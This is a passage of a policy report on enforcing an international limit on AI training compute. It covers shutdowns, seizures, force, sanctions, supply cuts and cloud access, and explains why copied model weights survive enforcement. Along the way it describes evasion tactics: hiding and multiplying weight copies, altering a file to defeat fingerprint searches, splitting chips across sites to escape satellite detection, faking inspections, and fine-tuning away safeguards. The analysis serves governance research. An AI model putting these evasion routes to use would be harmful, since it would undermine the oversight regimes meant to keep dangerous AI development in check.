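Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down its most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A model still being trained in secret would meet neither condition.

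## Shutting down, seizing and other measures

Refusing a licence has no effect on a chip whose licence check the operator has removed. The remaining responses act on the building, the supply chain or the violating government, so they don't depend on anything inside the chip. The table lists them roughly in order of speed. The times for force and sanctions are estimates from *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities* (Levi 2011), a working paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The other times are rough, and none of them includes the time taken to decide to act.

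| Measure | Who can do it | Time to take effect | What it needs beforehand | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power at the site | The operator, or inspectors who can reach the switches | Minutes to two days | Chips in known buildings, and access to them | Every chip in the building | Working chips that someone can switch on again |
| Ending cloud access | The cloud provider or its government | Hours to days | Knowledge of who the customer is | Runs on that provider's chips | Chips the violator owns or rents elsewhere |
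| Sealing or removing chips | Inspectors or police at the site | A day for seals, weeks for removal | Access, transport and storage | Use of those chips | Chips hidden elsewhere |
| Seizure under domestic law | The government of the territory | Days at a known site, seven months or more in smuggling cases | Legal powers and evidence | Use of the seized chips | Chips already abroad |
| Force | A state with the military means | Two weeks to several months | War plans and known targets | Chips at the targets | Hidden chips and a risk of war |
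| Sanctions | The violator's trading partners | Six months or more | A broad coalition | Nothing directly | Everything, until the violator gives in |
| Halting chips and spare parts | The countries where the suppliers are based | Months to years | Tracking of sales | Growth in the violator's stock | All the chips it already has |

None of these measures reaches a copy of the weights stored somewhere else.

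### Cutting the power

The simplest measure is a complete shutdown, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a last resort. In the 50,000-chip example, the site would draw about 50 megawatts, and cutting the power at its main switches would stop every chip, including those without a working licence check. If the inspectors who find the damage on day 30 could order this themselves, training would stop that day at about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the limit.

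To act that quickly, inspectors have to be nearby and have the authority to give the order. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. For sites without resident inspectors, they suggest in their draft agreement that a team should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A team from abroad might then arrive a day or two after the alarm, by which time the operator would have added as much as 3.5% of the permitted training total.

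The same draft would give countries 120 days to gather every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they are. Smaller owners might have to move theirs into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Without this step, inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

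A less drastic option would be to replace the fast network cables between the chips with slow ones. With 2025 methods, training moves much more data between chips than running a finished model does, so the site could keep serving its customers but could hardly train. A precautionary measure would therefore cost an honest operator less. However, recabling a large hall takes longer than switching it off, and new training methods might need less bandwidth.

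An operator can switch the power back on after the inspectors leave, and a seal on the switches would only show this afterwards. Inspectors could stay on site, monitor the electricity meter remotely, or take the chips away. If each server holds eight chips, as many do, 50,000 chips fill 6,250 servers, and a crew that removes 250 servers a day needs 25 days. The delay does little harm if the power is already off. The parties would still have to agree beforehand where to store the chips and who guards them.

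### If a state expels the inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten have the operator cut the power, which works only if the operator obeys. If the state hosting the 50,000 chips instead expels the inspectors and starts training on the same day, only people who answer to the violator can reach the switches. The fastest measure in the table is then no longer available.

Gathering the chips in known places still helps. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country updates a register of its chips' type, number and location at least every 90 days. Other governments would therefore know roughly how much time they had (58 days in this case) and could monitor the site's heat by satellite. Everyone would notice the expulsion, so the whole 58 days would be available for the response.

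Some of that time could go on arguing about what the expulsion means. Levi expected diplomatic support for a strike on Iran within days if inspectors had caught it secretly making weapons-grade uranium. If Iran threw the inspectors out while still making only low-enriched uranium, he thought support might take months, if it came at all. A state with AI chips could cause a similar delay by accusing the inspectors of spying and insisting that its data centres were only running chatbots. An agreement could weaken this excuse by making any large computation illegal while inspectors are absent. Similarly, American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. The state could still run its chips, but any large computation would already count as a violation.

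A state might also leave the agreement lawfully. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the state would have to hand over its large groups of chips or let inspectors disable them permanently. They concede that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in existing treaties. They also mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. A government prepared to expel inspectors probably wouldn't ship its chips abroad either, and it would need only two of the 12 months to reach the limit.

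The violator could also try to move the chips before anyone attacked the site. Levi makes a similar point about uranium, where a strike has to come before the material is moved to an unknown location. Chips are harder to use after a move, because they need a great deal of power and cooling. To stay below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find a data centre, the violator would have to divide 50,000 chips among at least six sites and reconnect them there, and the run would stop in the meantime.

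Shutdown from one point therefore works well against a company that breaks the rules in a country whose government wants to enforce them, but against the government itself it works only until the inspectors have to leave.

### Force and sanctions

Levi wanted to know how much warning the United States would need if Iran rushed to build a bomb. He estimated between two weeks and several months for a decisive military response. The bombing itself would take only a few nights. Two weeks would probably be enough if the plans already existed and leaders were ready to decide quickly, but he thought it could severely strain the United States, and he gave three reasons to want longer:

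- The United States might need diplomatic support, including permission to fly over other countries.
- Moving forces to protect allies from a counterattack would take at least a month, and perhaps two or three.
- American forces might be busy with another crisis, and Iran could be expected to choose such a moment.

He assumed a few months for the last of these, as an illustration, and added that it would make the second problem worse.

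Levi estimated that an economic response would take half a year or more. Sanctions would have to be close to comprehensive, probably including an embargo on Iranian oil, and even then they might fail. He thought that sanctions, unlike bombing, might also end work at undiscovered sites if they led to a settlement with thorough inspections. But there would have to be time for the inspections to work too, or Iran could use the promise of a deal to stall while it finished a weapon.

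These 2011 estimates concern uranium plants, so they give only a rough idea of the time an AI agreement would need. The next table applies them to the worked example, with monthly inspections and a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The right-hand column shows the largest number of chips an owner could have without reaching the limit before the response takes effect.

| Response, counted from the finding on day 30 | Training by 50,000 chips (FLOP) | Largest number of chips |
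|---|---|---|
| Force after two weeks | 7.6 × 10^25 | 66,000 |
| Force after three months | 2.1 × 10^26 | 24,000 |
| Sanctions that work after six months | 3.6 × 10^26 | 14,000 |

If all 50,000 chips keep running, only the fastest military response comes in time. Slower responses become more useful if the licence check still works on most chips. In the earlier case, where the operator had freed 10,000 chips and the other 40,000 stopped on day 37, the run would reach the limit on day 141. Force after three months would take effect on day 120, which is early enough. Sanctions would come too late unless the operator had freed no more than about 6,000 chips.

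Sanctions that come too late to stop the run may still discourage it. They add to the loss in Iklé's calculation if the violator believes beforehand that other countries will impose them and keep them in place.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states should try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before they use force, but they may skip these steps in emergencies. The timings above suggest that most real cases would be emergencies. A state that acts would have to say publicly, as soon as security permits, which facilities it is targeting and under what conditions it will stop. It could not use the action to take territory or change the government.

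The draft's precedents include the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which Israel began and the United States joined nine days later. Data centres would probably be easier to hit than Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Scher and colleagues expect that attackers could disable a data centre without much harm to people nearby, though many are close to cities. An attack would destroy only the chips at known sites, and something valuable may survive elsewhere, as Iran's enriched uranium appears to have done in 2025.

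The precedents involve countries without nuclear weapons. Levi's first condition for an effective strike was that it come before Iran could retaliate with a nuclear weapon, because after that the threat would presumably deter any attack. The United States and China have been able to retaliate with nuclear weapons for decades. Against either of them, force looks implausible, or at least far more dangerous than the two-week estimate suggests. A covert cyberattack might be less risky, but the attacker would have to prepare it long in advance, and the victim could repair the damage.

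### Seizing chips

A government can use its own courts and police against a company in its territory. If the chips are in a declared data centre, this could take days. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could seize the chips under its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes with fair compensation. At their 2025 estimate of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, compensation for 50,000 would be about $1.6 billion. Criminal law may allow a government to confiscate chips without paying, but prosecutors would have to show that someone broke the law.

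Smuggling cases show how long seizure takes when nobody knows where the chips are. The best-documented seizure came from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation centred on a company in Houston. According to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025), the company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. That was 14 months after the first exports and about seven months after the last, although agents may have seized some of it before the announcement.

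At the 2025 price of an H100, $160 million buys roughly 5,000 chips. They would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a seizure after 14 months would have come in time if it had recovered all of them. But it recovered only goods still on their way to China and other restricted places. The same chips would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a week.

Other cases have been at least as slow. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips through a Florida front company, in a scheme that reportedly began in 2023 (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (US Department of Justice, 2026) announced an arrest on 1 October 2026 over servers that had allegedly already reached China.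 Arrests may deter other smugglers, but they don't recover the servers.

Taiwan was more successful in that its authorities seized 56 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Prosecutors indicted nine people over the servers in August 2026 and allege that the other 74 reached China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers and police can stop goods that are still in their territory, but once the goods leave, they depend on a foreign government that may not want to help.

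The largest case also shows how unreliable a simple inspection can be. American prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok, and that the servers went on to China. Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the inspectors had seen dummies. Just before a US government inspection that December, a broker and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, 15 months after the count. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Inspectors who only count boxes and read labels could make the same mistake at a declared data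 centre. Electronic proof of identity from each chip, which the H100 can provide, would be harder to fake.

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports, citing Bloomberg, that US officials believe China has already smuggled in at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. If one operator could run them all together at the speed in the worked example, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in 25 days. Nvidia says it has followed the rules and that Chinese buyers no longer need to smuggle its products, because Huawei's have improved.

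### Cutting off chips, parts and cloud access

Governments can cut off the supply of new chips at a few points. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They conclude that, in the worst case, the countries involved could halt production altogether.

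These measures do little to stop a run that has already begun, because the violator trains on chips it already has. Suppose the operator's stock of chips would otherwise double every six months and new chips join the run as soon as they arrive. Cutting off deliveries on day 30 would then delay the run's passing the limit by little more than a day. Withholding spare parts would also do little. Nvidia told Maruccia's publication, TechSpot, that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. But if one chip in a hundred failed every month and the operator could replace none, the run would finish about half a day late.

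The effect on the next run is much larger. If the stock kept doubling every six months, the operator would have 200,000 chips after a year and could reach the limit in 15 days. Without new chips, it would need 58 days. According to Scher and colleagues, chips typically wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If the operator lost a quarter of its chips this way each year, it would need 77 days after one year and 103 after two. Each further month without supplies gives inspectors and governments more time to respond to a later violation.

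Cutting off chipmaking equipment works even more slowly but lasts longer, because a factory can produce chips for many years. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft would generally approve chip sales between members but require the council's consensus for sales of the machines that make the chips. It also lets the council cap yearly production so that no country can stockpile chips before leaving the agreement.

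Supply cuts can be evaded, however. Ansari points out that export controls alone can't show who uses a chip after the sale or whether it has passed through a third country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need export licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. By then, prosecutors had described several alleged routes to China through South-East Asia. A country with its own chip industry can also replace part of the lost supply, and China's industry is growing.

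Cloud access is the exception, because ending it can stop a training run that is under way. A provider can close an account within hours if it knows the customer is breaking the rules, but finding out is difficult. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where customers weren't trying to hide it. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, so that each saw only a modest amount of computing. Providers would have to share information about large customers to notice this. Closing accounts also can't stop a violator that trains in its own data centre.

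## Why the trained weights outlast the response

A response that stops every chip still leaves the violator with any copy of the weights that it has stored elsewhere.

### How long copying takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (1 TB). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also gives around 1 TB for the weights of the leading open models. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, which a link carrying 10 gigabits a second can move in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The crew that removes 250 servers a day would need 25 days to clear the 50,000 chips that did the training.

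A checkpoint for an exact restart is larger than the weights alone because training software usually also keeps two running averages for each weight and stores everything at higher precision. The total can reach 12 bytes per weight. A violator with only the weights could still resume training, but it would lose a little progress while the software rebuilt the averages.

| What the violator copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
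|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Full checkpoint at 12 bytes per weight | 12 TB | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |

The violator can copy the weights before inspectors arrive. If it sends a checkpoint off site once a day, it loses at most a day of training, even if inspectors cut the power the moment they see the damage. In the 50,000-chip example, a day of training is 1.7% of the limit.

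The weights can also be copied from many places because, as Barnett points out, a large run normally keeps them on many chips as well as in checkpoints. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every one of these copies, someone might still recover the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. This would be much easier for the owner than for an outside thief, because the owner has the hardware.

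### What an unfinished run is worth

Suppose the chips in the example stop on day 37 because the issuer has refused new licences. The response came in time by the earlier test, since the run had used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of the permitted 10^26. But the operator keeps the checkpoint even if the chips are seized, and can resume the run from it on other chips. If it later gets another 50,000 working chips, it needs only 3.6 × 10^25 more FLOP to reach the limit, which takes 21 days instead of 58.

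The next table shows how this affects inspections. The four stopping days come from responses discussed earlier, all of which took effect before the limit. The last two columns give the longest time inspectors could leave between visits and still catch a second attempt in time.

| First run stops on | Checkpoint (FLOP) | Second breakout time | Interval with a 7-day lag | Interval with a 14-day lag |
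|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first run | 0 | 58 days | 50 days | 43 days |
| Day 30 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 28 days | 20 days | 13 days |
| Day 37 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 21 days | 13 days | 6 days |
| Day 47 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 11 days | 3 days | none |
| Day 55 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 3 days | none | none |

With the original 31-day lag, no interval works after any of these stops. To restore the 58-day breakout time after a stop on day 37, the parties would have to cut the operator's allowance from 50,000 chips to about 18,000 and keep it there for as long as they believe the checkpoint exists.

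Progress also adds up over several attempts. If inspectors stop three violations after 20 days each, the violator still gets 60 days of training, which is enough to pass the limit even though each response was quick. The violator can also finish training elsewhere. The hidden site with 10,000 chips, which needed 289 days to train the model from scratch, could finish from the day-37 checkpoint in 104 days.

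A checkpoint loses value as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a violator starting from nothing a year later would need about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to match the original target, slightly less than it would take to finish the old checkpoint with the old methods. At the high end, matching the target would take about a day. So the checkpoint matters most in the first year or so, unless the agreement also restricts research, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. Those restrictions would slow everyone's progress but also keep old checkpoints valuable for longer.

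### Orders to delete a model

Governments have already ordered companies to destroy AI models, mostly over privacy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever. According to the FTC's press release, the company had switched on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built from users' pictures. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was the first time the FTC had required a company to delete both improperly obtained data and the intellectual property developed from it.

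The reasoning resembles Iklé's. A company that only has to delete the photos keeps what it gained by misusing them. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* reports the view of Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, that the violator should forfeit the fruits of its deception. The order is meant to reduce K, what the violator keeps after being caught, to zero.

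Whether deletion succeeds depends largely on the company's word. Everalbum had to submit a compliance report after one year, and the FTC promised to publish it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

Enforcement was no stricter in a 2026 case. In 2014, the face-recognition company Clarifai received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid without the users' knowledge. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them after the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. It certified to the FTC that the photos were gone, but its statement about the models went to the office of a member of Congress, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid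 User Photos* (2026). By then, Clarifai had held the photos for about 12 years.

A company's word that it has destroyed a forbidden model may be good enough. An American company that lies to a regulator risks heavy penalties, and any employee who knows about a hidden copy can report it. The company would also have trouble earning money from the model, because customers would see the product. But a state answers to no regulator and can use a forbidden model it has trained in secret, for instance to write software for its intelligence services.

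The practice may weaken even in the United States. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*.

### Proving that a memory is empty

A treaty could require inspectors to watch the erasure instead of relying on the company's word. They would need to overwrite or shred the disks, because an ordinary delete command usually removes only the record of where the file is stored. They would also need to know they had the right file, since a violator could hand over a checkpoint from the second week of training and keep the one from the fifth. If the chips had recorded fingerprints of the weights during the run, inspectors could check the file against them, but an operator that tampered with its chips may well have stopped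 those records too.

Computer scientists have worked on a way to check erasure without trusting the machine's owner. It is called a proof of secure erasure, and it relies on filling the memory with something else:

1. The inspector sends the machine a short random number.
2. From this number, the machine computes a very long series of values and writes them over its entire memory. Each value depends on earlier ones, so there is no shortcut to a value in the middle.
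3. The inspector asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows only a very short time for each answer.
4. A machine that has kept other data in one of those locations has to recompute the missing value, and runs out of time.

*Memory Wipes*, an engineering blog post by samdorey, describes a version for AI servers and reports tests on Nvidia's H200 chips. The time limit is one millisecond. The server's main processor can do about 40,900 steps of the computation in that time, but recomputing a missing value takes at least 65,536. From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes.

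Disks are much slower to wipe. Filling a 1 TB drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, seven times as long as sending its contents over the 10-gigabit link, and the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system could take more than a day. In the 50,000-chip example, a day is a small delay once the chips are off. Wiping everything at the same moment is harder, but necessary because the owner could otherwise move the weights from one disk to the next ahead of the wipe. The wipe also has to include the network switches, which have their own memory.

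A little memory also has to stay unwiped because it holds the wiping software. *Memory Wipes* sets a target of less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) per system. If each of the site's 6,250 servers kept that much, together they could hold 6.7 TB, or six copies of the weights. This is an upper bound, and inspectors could examine the unwiped memory by other means, but it shows how small a terabyte is compared with the site's total memory.

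*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several methods and finds that one with a formal security proof erases the whole memory but may be too slow for anything except small devices, while a faster one erases only a small fraction. Most older methods also assume that the machine cannot get outside help during the test, because a second computer could work out the answers while the first kept its data. *Memory Wipes* takes its graph of values from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024), which proves that its methods work even when the machine has outside helpers.

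Engineering may well become good enough to show that a particular server no longer contains the weights. But the proof would cover only the memory tested, so the violator could still have a copy on a drive kept elsewhere.

### Finding every copy

Inspectors who sample chips for tampering have to find only one opened enclosure, so the odds favour them, but they have to find every copy of the weights. If the violator has made ten copies and inspectors have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they find all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With 20 copies, the figure is about 12%. Each extra copy costs the violator only the price of a drive. The violator can also defeat a search for the file's fingerprint by changing a single number in the file.

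Barnett concludes that nobody knows how to verify the deletion of a model's weights. He thinks that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that every copy is gone, even if it is. He also co-wrote Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which aims to prevent such models from being trained at all, so this conclusion supports his own proposal. But the conclusion follows from how easily files can be copied, and nothing in the work on erasure contradicts it.

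The violator also has less reason to delete its copies, because a government that really destroyed them would face the same suspicion as one that kept them, and perhaps the same sanctions, without having the model. The parties could instead reward cooperation with the search, such as early access to the site and its staff, but a violator with one well-hidden copy could easily provide that access too.

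Inspectors would have a better chance of showing that no copy of the weights had left the site if they had monitored it since before the run began. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting fingerprinting taps, like those Cankaya suggested for the cables between chips, on every data cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. A gateway device would remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. If the taps worked and the inspectors then wiped the whole site at once, they could make a reasonable case that the weights had not escaped over the network.

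Someone could still carry the weights off the site on a drive. Guards and searches might prevent this at a site under full international control. In the 50,000-chip example, however, the operator had nearly a month between visits to open thousands of enclosures. If it could do that unnoticed, inspectors could not account for every drive. Barnett would monitor the developer closely after discovering the tampering, but he accepts that the weights may have left before the monitoring began.

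People may be more useful than instruments at this stage. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and a technician who moved a drive can say where it went. A tip can reveal a copy, but a lack of tips is only weak evidence that no copy exists.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a data-protection commentary on European guidelines for making data anonymous, treats weights in a similar way, although it focuses on personal information that a model may have absorbed. It counts weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, even when the developer has shared them with only one known partner. It therefore expects tests before release to show that the weights are safe, with a margin for stronger attacks later.

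### What remains besides the file

Even if inspectors found every copy of the weights, the violator would still be better off than before it cheated. Its staff would know which settings made the run stable, which faults interrupted it and which ideas failed, so a second attempt could skip much of the trial and error. The violator would also have the training data, which may have taken months to collect and clean.

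The nuclear record offers little hope of reversing this. According to the Arms Control Association, American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had the technical ability to build a bomb but had not decided to do so. Limits on centrifuges and uranium could lengthen the time Iran would need, but they could not remove the knowledge. Governments can at least keep track of the people who have such knowledge. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable AI models, so a government might struggle to hire many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. He suggests interviewing these researchers regularly about their work.

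A violator can also transfer some of the illicit model's abilities to another model before the original is deleted. In distillation, a developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a smaller one to give similar answers. Ten billion tokens (short pieces of words) of answers take up about 40 gigabytes, one twenty-fifth the size of the original weights. The smaller model would have different weights, so a search for the original's fingerprint would miss it. Training it might also stay well below the FLOP limit, so on paper the model would be lawful.

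The Everalbum settlement covers models "developed in whole or in part" from users' biometric data, and a treaty could similarly ban any model trained on the outputs of a forbidden one. Inspectors would then have to establish where a model's training data came from, which is easier with a whistleblower or complete usage records than with the weights alone.

### Plutonium and uranium that outlived detection

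Inspectors have known about illicit or suspicious nuclear material without being able to remove it. In 1992, the IAEA concluded from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and North Korea never accounted for the difference. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it shut down its reactor and let inspectors monitor about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs and stayed in the country. At the end of 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the following year it announced that it had extracted the plutonium. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

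The rods were much like a checkpoint, because the reactor had taken years to produce the plutonium in them and, by North Korea's account, extracting it took less than a year. The freeze usefully delayed the programme for about eight years, but North Korea was still close to the end of the process when the agreement broke down.

Iran's case is closer to seizing the chips while the file survives. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan that Iran has declared but not let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran already had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began, by the IAEA's last estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).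 In November 2026 the agency still could not say where this material was, or what had happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Some of the highly enriched uranium had reached 60%, well past the 20% mark, by which point about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade is done. In the chip example, a training run stopped on day 52 would be 90% of the way to the limit.

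The response also made the material harder to find. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted the uranium to weapons, but says it cannot rule this out. A government that bombed a data centre would probably lose inspectors' access in the same way, and with it the best chance of learning where the checkpoints went.

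The comparison understates the problem with weights, because uranium cannot be copied. Inspectors who find all 440.9 kilograms can weigh the material and stop looking, but if they find a terabyte of weights, they still don't know how many other copies exist. However, uranium stays useful for a bomb almost indefinitely, while an old checkpoint becomes less useful as better methods spread.

A country can also give up uranium. In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under that year's nuclear agreement, and so no longer had that material. A violator that hands over its weights may still have a copy.

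## Limiting what a violator can gain from the weights it keeps

Since nobody can prove that a violator has deleted its weights, other governments may have to settle for making the weights less useful. Running a model requires chips, so limiting the violator's chips also limits its use of the weights. How much this helps depends on how many chips the violator needs for its purposes.

### Running the model

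A 1 TB model fits in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 GB each. A violator would probably use two ordinary servers with eight chips each, which leaves 280 GB of working memory. The model fits on seven chips if its weights are stored at half a byte each. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would also allow sixteen H100s to be kept outside declared facilities.

Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP for a model with a trillion weights. At the speed in the worked example, 16 chips could produce at most 3,200 tokens a second, enough for 64 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so their limit could be higher. Serving ten million people who each use 20,000 tokens a day would take nearly 12,000 chips, and more at busy hours.

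The next table compares small and large sites. The third column shows how long the chips would need to finish the run that stopped on day 37 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Chips | Copies running at once | Time to finish the run | Chance that intelligence services find the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 178 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.9 years | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 104 days | Good |
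| 50,000 | 200,000 | 21 days | Very high |

Taking away most of the violator's chips removes most of the danger if the parties fear AI systems that do AI research by themselves, because 64 copies are a much smaller problem than 200,000. But one copy of a model may be enough to help someone make a biological weapon. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for controlling chips but accept that some small-scale uses carry major risks and need other approaches.

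Inspectors are unlikely to catch small-scale use. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring how people use a model means monitoring every place where it runs. The smallest data centre they mention as a possible target for monitoring has 1,000 H100s, about 60 times as many as the violator needs. They suggest confining the weights to a few secure buildings from the start, but this is no longer possible once a violator has its own copy, and the security could take many years to build if it has to withstand the most capable states.

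A violator with more chips can also get better answers from the same weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can improve its results by attempting a problem many times or reasoning for longer, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. According to Ansari, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute to run the model. An unfinished checkpoint might then already be good enough for the violator's purposes, which is a reason to restrict the violator's chips even after the training has stopped.

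### Further training and the chip allowance

Sixteen chips can adapt an existing model, though they can't finish a large training run. They would perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and the draft agreement requires no approval for training below that amount. That little extra training, usually called fine-tuning, can remove safeguards that a developer trained into a model, such as its refusal to answer certain questions.

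Small sites could also work together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) mentions a model of 32 billion weights trained across a worldwide network of computers that anyone could join. The violator's model is about 30 times larger, which makes this approach harder. But 63 groups of 16 chips would have the computing power of the 1,000-chip site in the table, so a ban on further training has to cover groups that look harmless individually.

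The other parties could also lower the number of chips the violator may own. In the earlier example, they had to cut its allowance from 50,000 to about 18,000 to restore the original breakout time. Gan calculates that, for a rival relying entirely on its own research, an agreement on his terms can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead when both have equal computing power. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the rival has half the leader's computing power and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. If illicit weights had moved a rival from 11.6 months behind to 4.9, cutting its computing power to a quarter of the leader's would offset the gain.

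Chip cuts slow a rival less if it learns mostly from the leader, as the follower does in Gan's main scenario. There, cutting the follower's chips by about 44% would slow its own research by 25% but lengthen its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's knowledge would lengthen that time to 14.9 months. The leader may therefore gain more from guarding its own research than from reducing the violator's chips.

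A lower chip allowance forces the violator to choose between running copies of the model and training the next one. The limit should also count chips that are mediocre for training but good for running models. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, objected to letting three Chinese firms receive more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. US export rules mostly exempted the H20 at the time, although it is powerful for running finished models.

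### Hosting and sale

A company that has trained a forbidden model probably wants customers, and advertising to the public makes it hard to hide from regulators. Governments could bar cloud providers from hosting the model and businesses from buying access to it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* identifies some leverage here, because heavy users of a model may need a cloud provider, which can check who they are. However, as developers distil large models into smaller ones, more of this use can move to users' own machines.

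Ansari finds that controls run by the hosting platform can survive fine-tuning, unlike controls inside the model. But providers have more trouble checking people who use a model than people who train one, because training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while use involves a great many small requests, often sent by other programs. A violator could also fine-tune the model and offer it under another name.

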